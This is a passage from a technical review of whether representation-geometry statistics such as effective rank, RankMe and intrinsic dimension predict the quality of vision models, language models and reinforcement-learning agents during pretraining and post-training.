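Thilak and colleagues found that I-JEPA's effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and that accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. RankMe's ability to rank models also changed during training. Across VICReg models compared at the same epoch (one pass through the training data), its Spearman correlation with accuracy fell from 0.61 at epoch 20 to 0.32 at epoch 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

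Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested label-free signals on runs in which the network was known to get worse. The training images were simulated particle showers generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how accurately a linear model could recover these factors from the network's vectors, a score called readability. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly without returning to its peak, while the training loss continued to fall and RankMe rose.

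Kakati tracked eleven signals, including all seven statistics from the 260-model comparison. After the decline began, eight of the eleven were more favorable for the declining runs than for runs without a decline. The eight included LiDAR and intrinsic dimension, which was the best predictor among finished models.

Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did not reliably detect the decline soon after it began. The best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 runs. One of these combinations, which used intrinsic dimension, also raised alarms in about half of the 13 runs that had not declined.

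The networks were small, and all the images came from one simulator. Ten runs with a different training method, which reconstructs hidden parts of the image, showed no decline, so the result does not indicate how common such declines are. When a decline occurred, the statistics were little help in choosing a checkpoint from before it. In all 28 declining runs used to test checkpoint selection, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline, and the typical loss of readability from choosing it was the same as from keeping the last checkpoint.

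## Language models: effective rank against loss and training settings

Small language models whose output weights have a higher effective rank tend to have a lower loss, but most of that relationship disappears after controlling for training settings such as batch size. The evidence on intrinsic dimension is also mixed. Experiments that deliberately change a model's geometry have not shown that using directions more evenly makes the model more capable.

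### 108 models with controlled settings

Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 vision models whose settings had been chosen by their developers. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their own language models so that they could vary the settings. These models follow the OLMo design and come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), with widths from 64 to 768. All were trained on the Pile.

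Each size has 18 versions. They differ in these settings:

- batch size, the number of passages the model processes between weight updates (32 to 512)
- weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero (0.01 to 0.5)
- the learning rate, and how far it falls by the end of training
- the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens).

Kulkarni and colleagues mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix (the output weights), computed from its singular values and expressed as a percentage of the highest possible value. This percentage does not depend on the model's inputs. They measured the representations separately, using the last token's vector at the final layer.

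Lower loss generally went with a higher rank in the output weights, but models with similar loss could have very different ranks. Models of 28 million parameters with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80%, and models of 4 million parameters with a loss around 6.5 had ranks from 10% to 80%. The worst models did not have the lowest ranks, and some models with a high rank performed poorly, mainly those trained on little text in large batches.

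Kulkarni and colleagues tested the models on programming languages to see how they handled unfamiliar text. Loss on this text rose almost linearly with loss on the Pile but had no consistent relationship with effective rank. A developer who wants to predict performance on new kinds of text would therefore do better to use the ordinary loss, which also needs no labels.

### How training settings move the rank

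| Change in settings | Effective rank of the output weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mostly in small models | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worsens in the smallest models, can improve in larger ones |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, depending on model size |
| Higher learning rate at the end of training | Rises somewhat | Worsens |
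| More training text | Rises | Improves |

Small batches probably lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text, which weakens this effect.

A training setting such as batch size can create or hide a correlation between effective rank and performance. As batch size grows, rank and performance at first improve together, but past some size the rank keeps rising while the loss gets worse. A researcher who trained only with small batches would conclude that a high rank predicts a good model, while one who used only very large batches could conclude the opposite.

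Similarly, the extra training text may not have caused the increase in rank. Kulkarni and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 512 as they added text, to limit the number of training steps, and larger batches raise the rank by themselves.

The table below gives Spearman correlations with loss on the Pile. A negative value means higher rank goes with lower loss. Asterisks mark statistically significant values.

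| Adjustment | Rank of output weights | Rank of final-layer representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70* | +0.77* |
| Linear, for model size and amount of text | −0.21* | −0.01 |
| For all training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Kulkarni and colleagues got a different result when they fitted a scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and amount of text, and correlated rank with the remaining error. The correlations were −0.72 and +0.73, almost identical to the unadjusted values. Kulkarni and colleagues take this to mean that rank captures something the scaling law misses, but the close match could also mean that the fitted law left much of the effect of model size in the error. In a separate test, adding either rank to a prediction based on size, computation and text changed the explained share of variance by less than one percentage point.

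The largest models may be an exception. Among models of the same size, and after adjustment for the other settings, the correlation between the rank of the output weights and loss was close to zero at 4 and 8 million parameters, about −0.24 at the next three sizes, and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the correlation at 75 million was statistically significant, and it could be due to chance. There were 18 models of each size, and six independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about a quarter of the time if there were no real correlation. The link could still be stronger in larger models, and 75 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

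### Final-layer representations

The representations used a larger share of their possible directions than the output weights did, and their share varied less between models. Batch size hardly changed their effective rank, although it clearly changed the loss. Strong weight decay raised the rank, a higher final learning rate lowered it, and adding training text had no consistent effect. Average cosine similarity tracked these changes in performance no better than effective rank did.

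Before adjustment, models with a higher rank have higher losses (a correlation of +0.77), probably because of width. Wider models have lower losses, and dividing rank by width tends to give them lower values, as it did with the vision models. Adjusting for size and text removes the correlation.

Representation statistics helped most in predicting loss after fine-tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the finished models further on Python code and, in a separate experiment, on mathematical web text. Adding the representations' effective rank to the predictors explained another 7% of the variance in the new loss for Python, but only 3% for mathematics. Average cosine similarity was even less consistent. After adjustment for training settings, its correlation with the fine-tuned models' loss on the Pile was +0.27 for Python and −0.27 for mathematics, both statistically significant.

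### Why some small models get worse

The performance of small Pythia models gets worse late in pretraining, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that loss rose in models of up to 410 million parameters. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on the science quiz SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one.

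At about the same time, the average cosine similarity of final-layer representations rose abruptly in models of up to 160 million parameters. The singular values of the output weights had been growing more equal, but one then suddenly became much larger than the rest.

Godey and colleagues explain saturation through the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its scores for all tokens by multiplying the hidden state by the output weights. If the hidden state has 128 coordinates, the table of scores across all contexts has a rank of at most 128. The probabilities of real text may require a much higher rank, in which case a narrow model cannot match them in every context.

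To test how much width matters, researchers froze several trained models and fitted new output weights with a limited rank. Performance dropped noticeably once the limit fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. This is good evidence that a narrow output layer hurts performance, but weaker evidence that it causes saturation, because a model's width stays the same throughout training and a fixed limit doesn't by itself make a model worse after it has reached its best.

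Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. Its architecture differed only in running the two parts of each layer in sequence rather than in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as the rank of its output weights dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. A second OLMo model, trained on less text in small batches, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise.

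Neither a narrow model nor a low rank is enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that saturation does not require low rank, but they report no model that saturates while its rank stays high, which they would need to show this. They suspect that Pythia's parallel layers contribute to saturation.

A sudden drop in effective rank could be a sign that the model is deteriorating, even if a low value is not. Pythia's rank fell abruptly, while the second OLMo model's fell gradually. However, this comparison rests on very few runs, and the loss already shows the deterioration.

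### Intrinsic dimension across language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension in five larger models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral). They applied the Gride estimator at every layer to the last-token vectors of sets of 10,000 passages, each 20 tokens long, drawn from three text collections.

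The dimension estimate peaked in the middle layers of all five models. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in four of them, and around layer 17 in OPT. It was much lower when the researchers shuffled the words, and untrained models had no peak. The peak therefore depends on both training and meaningful text, though Schulte and Rügamer's theorem casts doubt on whether it is a rise in true dimension.

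The peak also coincides with a change in what the vectors contain. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. In the layers within the peak, classifiers that judged whether a sentence was well formed or made sense reached or nearly reached their best accuracy, while those that predicted its length got worse.

The measure of model quality was surprisal, another name for the loss on each text. A higher peak went with lower surprisal, but not significantly (Spearman correlation −0.46, p = 0.09). An earlier peak also went with lower surprisal, and this correlation was significant (0.65, p = 0.01).

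These correlations treat each pairing of a model with a text collection as a separate observation, so five models yield 15 data points. If each model counted once, only a perfect rank correlation would be significant at the 5% level. Three of the points come from OPT, which has an unusually late peak. Because the loss is the measure of quality, the result cannot show that the peak adds information beyond the loss.

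*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) directly compared intrinsic dimension with accuracy. The study covered 28 open models and used multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, sentiment, cause and effect, and academic subjects. For the comparison, it used the output of the final layer's feed-forward part, the last addition to the hidden state.

Among the six Llama models, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy on all nine datasets with reported correlations. The correlations ranged from −0.14 on social science questions to −0.94 on SST2, a set of film reviews. With six models, only the SST2 correlation is statistically significant.

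Widening the comparison to every model that beat chance gave these Spearman correlations:

| Dataset | Correlation between dimension and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | −0.80 |
| COLD (cause and effect) | −0.71 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | −0.66 |
| MMLU humanities | −0.29 |
| MMLU science and technology | −0.21 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.18 |
| MMLU other subjects | −0.18 |
| AG News (topics) | −0.12 |
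| MMLU social sciences | +0.05 |

Joshi and colleagues say the correlation disappears in this wider group and call the estimate a very weak proxy for generalisation. That fits six of the datasets, but the other three still have strong correlations. The two cause-and-effect datasets, COPA and COLD, gave very different results, so the type of question does not explain which correlations are strong.

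The estimate can be misleading for individual models, because the model with the lower dimension may be less accurate. On MMLU's science and technology questions, GPT-Neo 1.3B had a dimension of 14.1 and answered 28% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral 7B had a dimension of 18.2 and answered 48% correctly.

Whether a higher or lower dimension is better also depends on the layer. Cheng and colleagues associate a better model with a higher dimension in the middle layers, while Joshi and colleagues associate it with a lower dimension at the end of the network. Both could be true, so researchers need to choose the layer before they see the results.

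### Changing the geometry on purpose

Correlations leave open whether geometry affects performance. A more direct test is to change the geometry and see what happens.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, did this while fine-tuning three language models on nine tasks. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the model towards a higher or lower isotropy score, depending on the sign of its weight. The score is 1 if the variance is equal in every direction and 0 if it all lies in one. Their formula simplifies to

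isotropy score = (PR − 1)/(*d* − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio and *d* is the number of coordinates. Raising the score therefore spreads the variance over more directions.

Rudman and Eickhoff corrected for the small-sample bias by mixing each training batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 token vectors. Performance fell by as much as 6% without the correction.

Lowering the isotropy score tended to improve performance, and raising it made performance worse on nearly all tasks and models. This contradicts the common view that anisotropy harms language models. Rudman and Eickhoff attribute the disagreement to poor measures. They also tested an older method that penalises high average cosine similarity, and found that it moved the mean of the vectors without changing how evenly the variance was spread.

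Other attempts to make models more isotropic have had little effect. According to Rudman and Eickhoff, a method by Zhou and colleagues that partly evens out BERT's final vectors produced minimal gains. Kulkarni and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues (2022) tested isotropy calibration, which is meant to restore isotropy in existing models, and found gains that were often not statistically significant.

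Kulkarni and colleagues also changed the geometry of the output weights by making their models use one matrix for both input and output. Sharing the matrix raised the effective rank at all three sizes they tested. The loss rose slightly at 4 and 28 million parameters and fell slightly at 75 million.

Each of these methods changes the training objective, the architecture or the vectors themselves as well as the geometry. The best geometry may also depend on the task. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a low rank may be enough for classification, where there are few possible answers, while open-ended writing may need a higher one. That would fit Rudman and Eickhoff's results if their tasks were mostly classification, but it would also mean that neither a higher nor a lower rank always indicates a more capable model.

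### A precedent from reinforcement learning

A similar dispute had already arisen in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by acting. Testing the agent in the real world can be expensive or dangerous, so a statistic that identified good agents without running them would be valuable.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) studies deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and trains partly on its own estimates. As training continued, the effective rank of the network's last hidden layer collapsed, and the collapse was strongly associated with poor performance. On Atari games, the rank still collapsed with a dataset four times larger.

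Their effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that together make up 99% of the total, so its values are not comparable with those of the entropy-based version.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, repeated the comparison over a much wider range of settings. With one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, they too found that agents with higher rank scored better on Atari games. When they included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents had excellent scores despite a collapsed rank, and others with high rank scored poorly.

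A later test covered 256 combinations of settings on two games. The correlation was strong in networks with the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, but not in networks with tanh, a smooth alternative. Switching from ReLU to tanh was also one of the two changes that most affected the rank. Gulcehre and colleagues link the late collapse in ReLU networks to "dead" units, which output zero and no longer contribute. Low rank in those networks may indicate a specific fault, which would explain why the correlation does not hold in other networks.

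Even in a ReLU network, a low rank alone did not distinguish an agent that had barely started learning from one that was failing. The rank fell within a handful of updates at the start of training, without harming the agent, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it collapsed again later, often along with the score. Agents with a low learning rate could have a low rank because they were still in the early stage, and agents with a high learning rate because they had reached the later collapse.

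Language models do not train on their own reward estimates during pretraining, so the same collapse does not necessarily occur in them. But in language-model research too, a correlation found under a few similar settings may not hold in a wider test, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' results.

### Does geometry predict ability at a fixed loss?

None of these studies shows that representation geometry predicts differences in ability between language models with the same loss. Kulkarni and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, but most of the outcomes they measure are losses on the Pile or other text.

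They did find one case in which the rank of the output weights provided information that the loss did not. Some of their 4-million-parameter models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss despite an extremely low rank. These models deteriorated badly when the researchers quantised them, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Across all 108 models, the link between rank and loss after quantisation was weak but remained significant after adjustment for training settings (−0.21 on the Pile and −0.22 on code). However, this result is about how well the weights tolerate rounding, and is little evidence of what a model can do.

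Models with the same loss can differ in ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* using simplified artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models until the loss was close to that minimum, then tested them on other tasks. Accuracy on those tasks kept improving with further training after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and normally trained models did better than models deliberately trained to keep the loss low but transfer badly.

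This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes score equally well at equal loss. Du and colleagues trained their models on real text, and those models were presumably still far from the lowest possible loss, whereas the differences Liu and colleagues describe are clearest near that minimum.

Flatness measures how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Among models with the same loss, flatter ones did better on the other tasks. Flatness describes the weights and the loss around them, so this result is not evidence for effective rank or intrinsic dimension.

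The experiment suggests that representations could contain useful information beyond the loss. The differences remained when Liu and colleagues used linear probes, so the vectors themselves differed. Computing effective rank and intrinsic dimension for the same models would directly test whether either statistic can detect the difference.

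## How geometry changes over language-model pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, a language model's effective rank typically falls, rises and then falls again, while its loss falls almost continuously. The model becomes more capable whether the rank is rising or falling, so the direction of the change is a poor indicator of capability. Post-training also raises or lowers effective rank, depending on the method.

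### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues followed Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint they computed the decay exponent and the eigenvalue version of effective rank from last-token vectors at the final layer. Both families went through three phases:

- Collapse, which they call "warmup". Effective rank drops quickly while the learning rate is still ramping up.
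- Expansion, or "entropy-seeking". The representations spread into more directions, effective rank grows two- to threefold, and the decay exponent falls.
- Compression, or "compression-seeking". Variance concentrates in the leading directions again, so effective rank falls and the exponent rises.

In the collapse phase, the models do little more than repeat themselves. Given a sentence about an old map on a table, OLMo-2 7B at step 1,000 repeatedly produced "The table was a large, large, and large". By step 920,000, it produced coherent prose.

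The sequence may not end after three phases. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of expanding and compressing again later in training, so a developer who sees the rank falling cannot assume it will keep falling.

### What the models learn in each phase

To find out what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared them with a much simpler model that only counts phrases. To predict the next token, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that appears anywhere in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, that run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, so most predictions were based on short phrases.

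They then calculated the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers. In all five Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation rose during expansion, peaked late in that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. This suggests that expansion is when the models learn which short phrases are common. The correlation also stops rising when other information begins to influence the predictions, so the levelling-off does not mean that the models later forgot the phrases.

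Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science quiz, rose throughout expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly during compression, rising suddenly at about the time the correlation with phrase counts levelled off. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to long-range context, which they consider necessary for TriviaQA but not for SciQ.

The rise has other possible explanations. Trivia questions are usually a sentence or two long, so the models may have improved by learning more facts, not by using more context. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues warned about, could also have made the rise steeper, because TriviaQA requires a model to produce the answer itself.

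### Why the correlation with accuracy is negative

Across checkpoints, a lower effective rank went with higher SciQ accuracy in all six models for which Li and colleagues report correlations:

| Model | Effective rank and accuracy | Decay exponent and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.76 | +0.81 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.71 | +0.67 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.64 | +0.69 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.89 | +0.84 |
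| Pythia 12B | −0.84 | +0.84 |
| OLMo-2 1B | −0.62 | +0.54 |

SciQ accuracy rose both when the rank was falling and during expansion, when the rank was rising. The sign of the overall relationship between rank and accuracy therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

Suppose accuracy improves at every one of ten checkpoints, while effective rank goes 100, 200, 300, 280, 260, 240, 220, 180, 160, 140. The Spearman correlation between the two is +1 over the first three checkpoints, −1 from the peak onwards, and −0.27 overall. If most of the checkpoints had been saved while effective rank was rising, the overall correlation could have been positive for the same training run.

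The correlation between effective rank and accuracy can depend on which checkpoints are analyzed. For OLMo-2 1B, the table gives a negative correlation, but in a separate fine-tuning experiment on the same model, Li and colleagues report that effective rank increased with more pretraining. Both can be true if the two analyses covered different parts of the run.

The strength of these correlations is not very informative, because SciQ accuracy rose for most of training and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

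### Which directions accuracy depends on

When Li and colleagues kept only each model's ten leading directions, SciQ accuracy collapsed in OLMo-2 7B and in the other five models they tested. Those five fell to between 20% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping 50 directions raised all six models only to between 31% and 33%. Removing those 50 directions and keeping the rest changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

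This complicates the idea that compression improves a model. Compression increases the leading directions' share of the variance, but the models' SciQ accuracy hardly depends on those directions. The accuracy gains probably come from changes in directions that have little influence on the top of the spectrum.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, suggests that weak directions can matter because the choice between likely tokens can depend on a small difference in their scores. For example, "cup" and "glass" are both likely after "She poured the milk into the", so a change that barely affects the scores as a whole can change which one the model predicts.

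Xu altered the final hidden states of ten models along the 5% of directions that the output weights amplify least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes. Li and colleagues ranked directions by the variance of the representations instead, so their weak directions may not be the same as Xu's.

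### A toy model with the same phases

To study why the phases occur, Li and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies each input by one matrix to get a hidden state, multiplies that by a second matrix W to get a score for each class, and converts the scores to probabilities. The classes stand for tokens.

Let F contain the hidden states of the training examples, one per row. Let A contain the errors, which are the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. With η as the learning rate, training changes F and W at these rates:

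dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ

dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

Two results follow:

1. FᵀF and WWᵀ change at the same rate. If they start equal they stay equal, so the hidden states and the output weights share the same principal directions and singular values.
2. Each singular value σᵢ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, |dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ, where gᵢ measures how closely the current errors line up with direction *i*. If two directions line up equally well and one has twice the singular value, it grows twice as fast.

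At the start of training, the size of the largest class limits how fast the singular values can change, and the model learns common classes before rare ones.

In a simulation, the common classes separated first, while the hidden states and output weights aligned. The hidden states then spread out, which made predictions for the common classes more confident and raised the effective rank. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The model had no spare dimensions for them, so it reused existing directions, and the effective rank fell as the strongest direction grew fastest.

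Three changes to the set-up each removed the final compression:

- making all classes equally common
- giving the model enough dimensions, in this case three for four classes, which is sufficient because adding the same amount to every score does not affect the probabilities
- replacing the cross-entropy loss, the kind used in language-model pretraining, with squared error.

With any of these changes, effective rank rose after the initial phase and did not fall again. Ordinary language models meet all three conditions for compression: some tokens are far more common than others, the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, and the loss is cross-entropy.

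The simulation shows that these conditions can produce compression, but not that they cause it in real language models. The toy model is linear, and the analysis assumes that learning one example does not affect the output for any other, an assumption Li and colleagues call unrealistic.

### If the phases come from token statistics

The toy model goes through all three phases even though it has no grammar or reasoning to learn. If language models compress for the same reason, compression would occur in any narrow model trained on text with common and rare tokens, whatever abilities the model was gaining. Compression would then indicate how far training had progressed, which the developer already knows from the step count and the loss.

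One test would be to train a model on text with the words in random order. Shuffling keeps the token frequencies but destroys most of the long-range structure. If effective rank still rose and then fell, compression would not be evidence that a model is learning to use long contexts.

Compression could still be indirectly linked to ability. In the toy model, compression begins when rare classes separate, and the answers to trivia questions are often rare names, so learning rare tokens could both lower the effective rank and raise TriviaQA scores. But a developer could learn little from compression about abilities that do not depend on rare tokens.

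### Different compression on the same text

Token statistics do not fully determine how far a model compresses. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 254-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They first trained three of the models on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial symbolic data: nested brackets, procedures such as sorting, or formal logical derivations.

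In all four, effective rank rose and later fell. The model that started with logic had the lowest effective rank during compression. It also did best on 17 simple tasks, such as manipulating strings and reading comprehension:

| Initial training | Perplexity on web text | Mean accuracy on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
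| Formal logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The four models had the same token frequencies, vocabulary and width during language training, so those cannot explain the difference in rank.

The last two rows also compare models at matching loss, which the experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues did not. The two models have the same perplexity, but the one with the lower effective rank is 7.1 percentage points more accurate. This is the most direct evidence so far that effective rank might carry information about ability that the loss does not.

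This evidence comes from only one pair of models, with one full training run each. If rank and ability were unrelated, the more accurate model would still have the lower rank half the time by chance. Starting with logic also changed other properties, including how much the layers differed from one another, and any of these could be more closely related to the improvement.

### Effective rank can fall as a model forgets

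A fall in effective rank can also accompany a loss of ability. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series (sequences of measurements such as temperatures or sales). They tracked effective rank, averaged over the model's 28 layers, on time series and Wikipedia text.

During a single training run, the model got better at forecasting time series and worse at predicting language, but effective rank fell on both kinds of input. It fell from about 50 to 27 on time series and from about 165 to 25 on Wikipedia text, where perplexity rose.

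The average hid differences between layers. On time series, effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones, so a researcher who measured only a middle layer would have reported an expansion.

Roger and colleagues also trained a copy of the model from random weights. Its effective rank fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps, which they compare to the initial collapse that Li and colleagues describe. They suggest that the pretrained model skipped this phase and went straight to selective compression. The toy model does not account for that compression, because this training did not use cross-entropy and had only as many possible output values as hidden-state coordinates (1,024).

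### Other measures over pretraining

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used an information-based measure and found expansion followed by compression in OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how much information the model's vectors contain about the input tokens and about the tokens that come next. Information about the next tokens increased first. Later, information about the input decreased, which brought the vectors closer to keeping only what helps with prediction.

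Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress in this sense, although Li and colleagues saw all three phases in much smaller Pythia models. A fall in effective rank therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has lost irrelevant information.

The information measure may be more useful for comparing models. Conklin and colleagues divided the information about the next tokens by the information about the input, and this ratio correlated significantly with performance on six benchmarks across six model families. Like the loss, the ratio can be computed without labelled answers. However, Conklin and colleagues also recount a reason for caution: earlier studies of small networks found that compression can depend on the activation function and that networks can generalise without compression.

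Architecture also affects effective rank. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Mamba models perform comparably to transformers, but their effective rank was higher in all but the final layers.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested how many dimensions each model needed by compressing a layer's vectors to fewer dimensions, reconstructing them, and measuring how much the predictions changed. The two models degraded at similar rates, except at Mamba's last layer, so the difference in effective rank did not correspond to a difference in how many dimensions they needed.

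In the same study, the nearest neighbours of each token's vector in Pythia matched those in the fully trained Mamba about as well after 5,000 steps (about 4% of Pythia's training) as they ever would. Pythia's overall geometry took much longer to stabilise, so a statistic based only on which tokens are neighbours would probably miss much of the later change.

Effective rank also does not measure where the leading directions point. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (2026), Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's vectors reflect the directions that the output weights amplify most, using random sets of the same number of directions as a baseline. At their best layers, seven Pythia models and three models from other families scored 9 to 24 standard deviations above the baseline.

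Pythia models with at least 2,048 coordinates kept this alignment throughout training. In models with 1,024 or fewer, it gradually disappeared from the late layers even though the loss kept improving. Xu traces this to a few dominant directions that moved away from the directions the output weights use. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the useful structure was still present.

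According to Xu, this difference between small and large models is not visible in spectral statistics or the loss. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who found the same three phases at every size. Two models can show the same rise and fall in effective rank while their representations become organised differently.

### Post-training raises and lowers effective rank

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of post-training:

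| Stage | Training material | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good responses | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of responses, one of them preferred | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems whose answers a program can check | Falls |

Developers use all three stages to improve a model, but rank rises in the first two and falls in the third. So a change in rank in either direction is not a consistent sign of progress across stages.

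Li and colleagues suggest that DPO raises the rank because its loss has the same mathematical form as the contrastive losses that spread out the representations of vision models. DPO contrasts one preferred response with one rejected response at a time.

They link the rise during supervised fine-tuning to memorising the training examples, which could make a model less robust on other data. To test this, they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations, Anthropic-HH. Later checkpoints had lower loss on new examples from that set, but loss on a second set, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly.

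They also fine-tuned copies on AlpacaFarm and used another language model to judge the two versions' responses. The version trained on Anthropic-HH won 14% of comparisons when it started from an early checkpoint and 9% when it started from a late one. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank but also more pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the rank contributed to the loss of robustness.

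### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

To study the fall in rank during reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues gave the model problems from American mathematics competitions. They scored it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of N sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from N. They sampled 512 answers per problem.

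After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than before on pass@16 but lower on pass@256. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Correct answers to problem 1 | Correct answers to problem 2 | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 of 512 | 2 of 512 | 40% | 88% |
| After | 400 of 512 | 0 of 512 | 50% | 50% |

The model has become much more reliable on the first problem but no longer solves the second. Whether it has become more capable depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether they can recognise a correct answer. Effective rank is a single number, so it cannot track both scores when they move in opposite directions.

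*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) describes similar results for other models, from earlier research covering six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The trained models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search a wider range of solutions and that compression narrows its answers, but evidence from other models makes this doubtful. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model through the same three types of training. One version's answers lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and the other's during DPO, the two stages in which Tülu's effective rank rose.

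That study measured variety partly with the Vendi Score, which applies the effective-rank formula to the similarities between several answers to one prompt. With 16 answers per prompt, the score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers in the base model to about 1.8 after post-training. Li and colleagues instead measured how far apart the vectors for different passages are. Post-training could separate different prompts more clearly while making the answers to each one more alike. Effective rank would then rise as variety fell. Measuring both on the same checkpoints would show whether this happens.

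## Whether geometry changes before behaviour does

In small networks trained on simple tasks, effective rank changes before accuracy on the harder tasks. But it changes at the start of training for every task, so it is little help in predicting which skill will appear or when. The local learning coefficient, which describes the weights instead of the representations, changes at about the same time as behaviour. Some skills also appear at different times in otherwise identical runs, or not at all in some of them, which may limit what any statistic can predict.

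### Eight skills in one network

Billa built a setting in which the point in training when each new skill appears is known. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covers five transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each network learns eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a bit string, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task has three levels of difficulty, such as one-digit to three-digit numbers for addition. This gives 24 combinations of task and difficulty per network, or 120 in total.

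Billa saved 206 checkpoints for each of the three smaller networks and 256 for each of the two larger ones. At each checkpoint, Billa tested accuracy on 1,000 examples of every combination and computed RankMe separately for each task. The first version dates emergence by the 10% accuracy threshold.

After the early collapse, RankMe partly recovered. How far it had fallen depended on the task. A later version of the study gives the lowest values, averaged over the five sizes:

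| Task | Lowest RankMe | Standard deviation across sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 2.12 | 0.17 |
| Addition | 3.93 | 0.70 |
| Multiplication | 5.25 | 2.18 |

### Which measure moves first

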